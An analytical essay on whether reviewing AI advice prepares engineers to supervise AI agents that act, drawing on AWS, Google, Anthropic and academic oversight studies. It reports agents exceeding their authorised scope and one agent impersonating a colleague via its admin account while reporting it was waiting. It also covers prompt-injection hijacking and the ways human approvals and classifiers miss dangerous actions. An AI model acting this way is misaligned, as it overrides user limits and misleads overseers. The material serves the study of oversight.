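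A longer advisory stage therefore doesn't always produce better reviewers. Reviewers might learn more from three months that include failure drills, regular unaided diagnoses and quick feedback than from two years of nearly perfect advice, although none of these studies compared the two. A firm also needs to recheck catch rates late in the stage, because a good result from the first month may no longer hold.

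The risk is greatest when something changes. Suppose the AI's supplier releases a new version, or the shop moves to an unfamiliar database, and the error rate returns to 10%. If the engineer still catches only 30% of errors, she will miss errors in 7% of all diagnoses, compared with 2% when she began.

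## Whether a good advisory record justifies authority to act

By the end of an advisory stage, a firm has a record of the system's advice and people who have practised judging it. Supporters of starting with advice want to use both when deciding whether to let the system act. The firm has to examine the two separately, because the record is evidence of how often the system is wrong and the practice affects whether people can supervise it. A system could have an excellent record at a firm whose engineers could not stop it if it went wrong.

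### What an approval rate can hide

Reviewers reject some advice because it is wrong and they notice, and some because it is right and they doubt it. If r is the share of advice they reject (in the earlier formula it was the cost of a review), then

r = e × c + (1 − e) × f

where, as before, e is the error rate, c the catch rate and f the false rejection rate. Suppose reviewers approve about 97% of recommendations and wrongly reject 1% of the good ones. Very different systems could produce this result:

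| Error rate | Catch rate | Approved | Passed errors, as a share of all recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 97% | 3.0% |
| 2.2% | 90% | 97% | 0.22% |

Both systems have the same approval rate, but nearly 14 times as many errors get through in the first case. Both would pass the 90% approval threshold in *The Read-Only Ratchet*.

If a firm instead counts how often advice led to harm, it is measuring the system and the reviewer together. The better the reviewer, the more this count understates how often the system would do harm alone. In the first case, 3.0% of recommendations do harm while the reviewer is checking them, and this rises to 5.0% if the firm lets the system act alone. In the second case, the figure rises tenfold, from 0.22% to 2.2%.

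### Planted errors as a measurement

Planted errors, which can also serve as practice, give the firm a way to estimate the catch rate. It inserts mistakes it knows about and counts how many the reviewers reject. The equation above then yields the error rate of the real advice:

e = (r − f) / (c − f)

The rejection rate, r, must leave out the planted errors. If reviewers reject 2.95% of real advice, wrongly reject 1% of good advice and catch 40 of 100 planted errors, the error rate of the real advice is (2.95 − 1) / (40 − 1), or 5%.

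This is a rough estimate. With 40 catches out of 100, the true catch rate could plausibly be between 31% and 50%, which puts the error rate between 4.0% and 6.5%. With eight catches out of 20, the error rate could be between 3.2% and 9.3%. The result also depends heavily on the false rejection rate. If that were zero, the error rate in the example would be 7.4%, and if it were 2%, the error rate would be 2.5%. The firm can estimate the false rejection rate by mixing in recommendations that an expert has already confirmed.

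The calculation assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as natural ones. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of the planted errors but only 40% of the real ones. The firm would conclude that 2.5% of the advice is wrong and that reviewers miss errors in 0.5% of it, when the true figures are 5% and 3%. Planting the system's past mistakes is probably better than inventing new ones, but the firm only has those that somebody noticed, which may be easier to spot than average.

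Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of whether people who approve an agent's actions catch dangerous ones. Claude Code is a coding agent that can ask its user for permission before it runs a command, and users approve 97% of these requests. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with it in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

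Nobody can work out the error rate from Anthropic's figures, because Anthropic measured the catch rate but not the false rejection rate. If the false rejection rate were 1%, the formula and the 97% approval rate would imply that about 16% of real requests were dangerous, which is hard to believe. If it were 2.9%, the figure would be just under 1%. Most of the requests that users turn down are probably harmless commands they didn't want.

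Anthropic used the result to argue for its own product, a classifier that blocked 89% of the same commands without asking anyone. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real developer. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement, Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests wear people down, but points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that it has largely stopped attacks in which planted text hijacks the agent.

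### How many clean cases are enough

If a system gets through n cases without an error, the highest error rate that is still compatible with this at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an AI system has given advice in 50 cases with no errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate is about 5.8%, because a system that is wrong that often has a one in twenty chance of getting through 50 cases without a mistake. If reviewers notice only 40% of errors, a clean record means only that nobody noticed one, and the limit rises to about 14.5%.

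| Cases in a row with no known error | Possible error rate if people notice every error | Possible error rate if they notice 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 23.8% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 14.5% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| 748 | 0.4% | 1.0% |

*The Read-Only Ratchet* requires thirty clean days, which corresponds to the top row if there is one outage a night. An online shop whose engineers notice 40% of errors would need about two years of clean nights to conclude that the error rate is below 1%, and by then the supplier would surely have replaced the model.

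The calculation also assumes that future cases will resemble past ones. Suppose 45 of the 50 cases were restarts of a stuck server and five were rollbacks of a release. Five rollbacks without an error are compatible with an error rate of 45%, even if people notice every error. Pan is therefore right to widen a system's authority one task at a time, but each task then needs its own cases, and these will take longest to collect for the rarer and more dangerous repairs.

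### Promotion by score at AWS

*Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, proposes setting an agent's permissions automatically based on its record. Each agent gets a score from 0 to 100 for its last 50 actions. Accuracy counts for 25% of the score; safety, consistency and compliance for 20% each; and efficiency for 15%. Every new agent starts in the lowest tier, however well it did in tests.

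| Tier | Score range | Score needed to enter | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1, probation | 0–40 | – | Read and list data |
| T2, supervised | 41–70 | 46 | Write as well, but a person approves high-risk actions |
| T3, trusted | 71–90 | 76 | Execute and modify, while software flags anomalies for review |
| T4, autonomous | 91–100 | 96 | Everything, with an audit afterwards |

T1 is the only read-only tier. To move up, an agent must keep its score above the entry level for a window of 50 actions. It moves down immediately if its safety score drops below a minimum or if the software detects an attempt to hijack it. It makes sense to demote faster than promote, because a single forbidden deletion proves that something is wrong, while even 50 flawless actions are consistent with an error rate as high as 5.8%. If AWS means that the score must stay high for 50 more actions after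 the first full window, the agent needs about 100 actions, and its error rate could still be as high as about 3%.

AWS doesn't require flawless actions, however. If each component is a percentage, an agent that never completed a task correctly could score 75 by being perfect on every other component. That score would give it write access, one point short of T3. An agent with 84% accuracy could reach T4 in the same way, and would stay there until its accuracy fell below 64%. In practice, an agent that is often wrong would probably lose points for consistency or efficiency too. AWS offers the weights as a template to adjust, but a firm that copies them should set a separate minimum for accuracy, as the scheme already does for safety.

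Human operators' approval rate caps an agent's safety score, so if they reject 30% of the actions it proposes, the score can't exceed 70. In the example with a 97% approval rate, the cap is 97 whether the operators catch 40% of errors or 90%. Operators who approve everything without looking effectively remove the cap, which helps the agent gain authority. If an agent is wrong 5% of the time and operators reject only its errors, catching 90% of them caps the score at 95.5, while catching 40% caps it at 98.

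AWS plants artificial tasks in a small share of the real traffic and checks whether the agent uses the expected tools in the expected order and avoids forbidden ones. Each new version must also pass tests that include attempted attacks before it goes live, and a single unauthorised action blocks the release. These cases test only the agent, although T2 depends on the reviewer to stop high-risk actions. AWS could test her too by putting wrong proposals in her approval queue and making sure that they never run, as in Anthropic's experiment.

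The strongest part of the scheme is the software outside the agent that enforces each tier's permissions. It doesn't depend on the score, and it refuses anything that no rule allows. An agent that reaches T2 without deserving it still can't use the tools reserved for T3.

### Promotion by verified cases at Google

Google's tests on past incidents avoid much of this difficulty. A program compares the agent's proposed repair with the verified one, so nobody has to notice the error during an outage. The tests would therefore need only 299 correct answers in a row to conclude that the error rate is below 1%, instead of the 748 live cases the shop needs.

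Papapanagiotou and colleagues grade the answers by quality. Human experts have verified the "Gold" labels. Software produces the other two grades, using rules of thumb for "Bronze" and a better method, which Google calibrates against the Gold labels, for "Silver". The grades matter because a wrong label distorts the agent's measured accuracy. Suppose an agent is right in 95% of incidents and a tenth of the labels are wrong. If the agent's mistakes are unrelated to the errors in the labels, the agent will match the label only about 86% of the time. If the labelling software tends to make the same mistakes as the agent, the agent will look better than it is. Google has experts check a varied sample of incidents to estimate the agent's true precision, not just its agreement with the labels.

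In Google's tests, an agent that proposes a "rollback" gets credit only if it names the exact program and version given in the verified answer. A language model separately grades the agent's reasoning. Google repeats the tests every night on recent incidents, which helps it notice when an agent's performance declines because the services have changed.

The test's answers still depend on human review, because Gold labels can start as the software's suggestions. An engineer who accepts a plausible but wrong suggestion adds that mistake to the test. The risk is probably smaller than with advice during an outage, because she has just dealt with the incident and knows what she did.

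A more serious limitation of testing an agent on past incidents is that its actions can't change them. An agent that proposes the wrong repair in a test loses a point, but one that carries it out on a live service has to continue from the situation its mistake created, and the record of the original incident doesn't show the right response to that situation. These tests are therefore better evidence of how an agent would handle a single repair than of how it would handle an incident that takes several steps to resolve.

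In 2026, agents exceeded the scope their users had authorised. For example, Anthropic found that agents in coding sessions had taken harmful actions that nobody had explicitly requested. A record of advice cannot reveal this error, because a system that only advises cannot act beyond its instructions.

### From one recommendation to a stream of actions

A reviewer of advice judges one finished claim, and nothing happens until she has made up her mind. Once the system acts, her task changes:

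| | Judging a recommendation | Approving a proposed action | Supervising an agent that acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she looks at | A finished diagnosis or proposal | A finished proposal, often one of many | Actions as they happen, or a log of them |
| Time available | Until she chooses to use it | Until she clicks | Until the harm occurs |
| How she stops an error | She leaves the advice unused | She refuses | She interrupts the agent |
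| What remains to be done | Find a better answer | Find a better answer | Repair whatever the agent has already changed |

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers who work with software agents. They found at least four kinds of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning together with the agent, monitoring it as it works, and reviewing the result. During an advisory stage, oversight is mostly reviewing results.

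Approval before each action seems closest to reviewing advice, so some of the reviewer's skill should carry over. But the engineer in the outage gets one diagnosis a night, while a developer who approves each of an agent's commands may get hundreds of requests a day. Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its requests to run a command. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since a plan contains more to disagree with, but they suggest that people who scrutinise a proposal may check the steps that carry it out less carefully.

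Supervising an agent that acts alone is harder still, because a mistake may not look like one until much later. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator. Instead of looking Turner up, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A recommendation to rename the account would have looked absurd, but a supervisor who glanced at the agent ten minutes after it acted would have seen only that it was waiting.

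Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The original error typically occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap before the visible failure was 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the failure, but in 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. An attentive person could often have noticed this evidence before the run failed.

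Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. These figures are somewhat uncertain because a language model labelled all the runs. Wang and colleagues also studied only failures, so the figures leave out runs in which somebody caught the error in time.

A good reviewer can lose much of her advantage if she notices errors too late. Suppose she catches 90% of errors in advice, so 10% get through. When she supervises an agent, she still notices 90%, but only half of those before the action takes effect, and she can fully undo half of the ones she notices late. She stops 45% of the errors and reverses another 22.5%. The remaining 32.5% cause lasting harm, more than three times the 10% that got through when she reviewed advice. Supervising the agent therefore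 takes speed and a way to undo damage, as well as good judgment.

In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 48 people supervised agents operating live websites under four oversight arrangements. Plan-based arrangements were associated with fewer problematic actions, but not with equally strong gains in people's success at stopping such actions once they were visible. Reviewing a plan resembles reviewing advice, so this result hints that skill at reviewing advice doesn't guarantee skill at noticing and stopping problematic actions in time. However, the study compared arrangements and did not train anyone in plan review first.

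People can oversee an agent better if it pauses for them. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, 16 people used a spreadsheet agent that let them intervene at each step, and they found errors that a review of the finished sheet would have missed. Pausing works for tasks such as budgeting, where the agent can wait, but it gives up the speed that would lead a firm to let an agent handle an outage. Better displays alone may not be enough. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight (2026)* describes a new way of presenting an agent's work that helped people find errors faster and made them more confident but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy.

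### How experienced users supervise Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives an idea of how people change their supervision as they get used to an agent. Users of Claude Code can approve each action separately or let it take every action without asking. Users with fewer than 50 sessions choose full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure is over 40%. At the same time, they interrupt the agent more often. Users with around 10 sessions interrupt in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. (A turn is one uninterrupted stretch of the agent's work.)

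Anthropic thinks experienced users have changed how they supervise agents and have developed better instincts for when to step in. Someone who approves every action in advance has little reason to interrupt the agent, while someone who lets it run watches it and intervenes when something goes wrong.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* emphasizes instead that experienced users give the agent much more freedom but do not intervene much more often. They leave about 91% of turns uninterrupted, and many of them may have stopped paying close attention. Anthropic itself says the extra interruptions may have other causes. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Claude Code's default settings also push beginners towards approving each action, so part of the change may just be people adjusting the product to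 their taste.

The people with 750 sessions may have been unusual from the start, too. The data cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026, so these people ran about five sessions a day. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with catching errors. Of 500,000 sampled interruptions, 32%, the largest group, supplied missing technical context or corrections, but 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and others came because users wanted to take the next step themselves.

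Anthropic did not measure a catch rate, and an interruption rate is as ambiguous as a rejection rate. Suppose people needlessly interrupt 1% of all turns. Their total interruption rate would be 9% if 10% of turns went wrong and they caught 80% of those, missing a problem in 2% of all turns. It would also be 9% if 20% of turns went wrong and they caught 40% of those, missing a problem in 12% of all turns. The figures therefore don't show whether experience makes people better supervisors or careless ones.

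### Whether the skill transfers

There seems to be no direct study of whether people who have learned to review advice are better at supervising a system that acts. Such a study would have to measure the same people at both tasks, or compare them with people who skipped the advisory stage.

The nearest evidence comes from *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), in which 36 people each completed six Python programming tasks with an agent that edited the code directly. Two of the tasks each contained a planted defect that the automatic checks did not detect. Participants, who had been told that the checks covered only basic functions, found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%).

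People who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely did, but success rose with programming skill, from 16.7% among beginners to 57.1% among advanced programmers. If this holds more widely, a firm should worry less about how long its engineers have used the AI and more about whether they still understand the work. However, there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, participants rated their own skill and experience, and 36 people are too few to rule out a modest benefit from practice with agents.

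Participants improved during the session, fixing 27.8% of the hidden defects in the first half and 51.4% in the second, after they had seen how their first solutions had done. The study had no comparison group without this feedback, so they may simply have become used to the tasks.

The effect of a warning seems to have been brief. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came directly after a task in which the checks had visibly failed, but in only 1 of 11 when they had completed a task with correct code in between. Those 11 cases involved only six people, so the true difference could be much smaller. Still, an advisory stage is meant to prepare people for errors that may come months later, and a single task with correct code may have been enough to make these participants less alert.

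A firm also cannot rely on its engineers' confidence to decide when an agent is ready to act. When participants left the defect in place, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five in 79% of cases. This is a problem for any scheme that treats growing human trust as a reason to promote an agent, as Google's partly does.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop (2026)* recommends that organisations measure how well oversight works, as they would any other property of a system. To test whether reviewing AI advice prepares engineers to supervise an agent that can act, a researcher could randomly assign them to spend three months either reviewing advice or doing the same work without AI. Both groups would then supervise an agent that sometimes makes a planted wrong change. If reviewing advice raised the share of wrong changes that engineers stopped from 40% to 60%,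 a study with about 95 engineers in each group and one planted change per engineer would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Few firms have that many engineers to spare, but any firm can run drills before it gives a system more authority. The online shop could have the agent roll back the wrong release on a copy of the payment service, and record whether the engineer notices, how long she takes to stop it, and whether she gets payments working again. The limit of small samples applies to people as well. If the shop's engineers passed all 20 drills, they might still fail about one time in seven.
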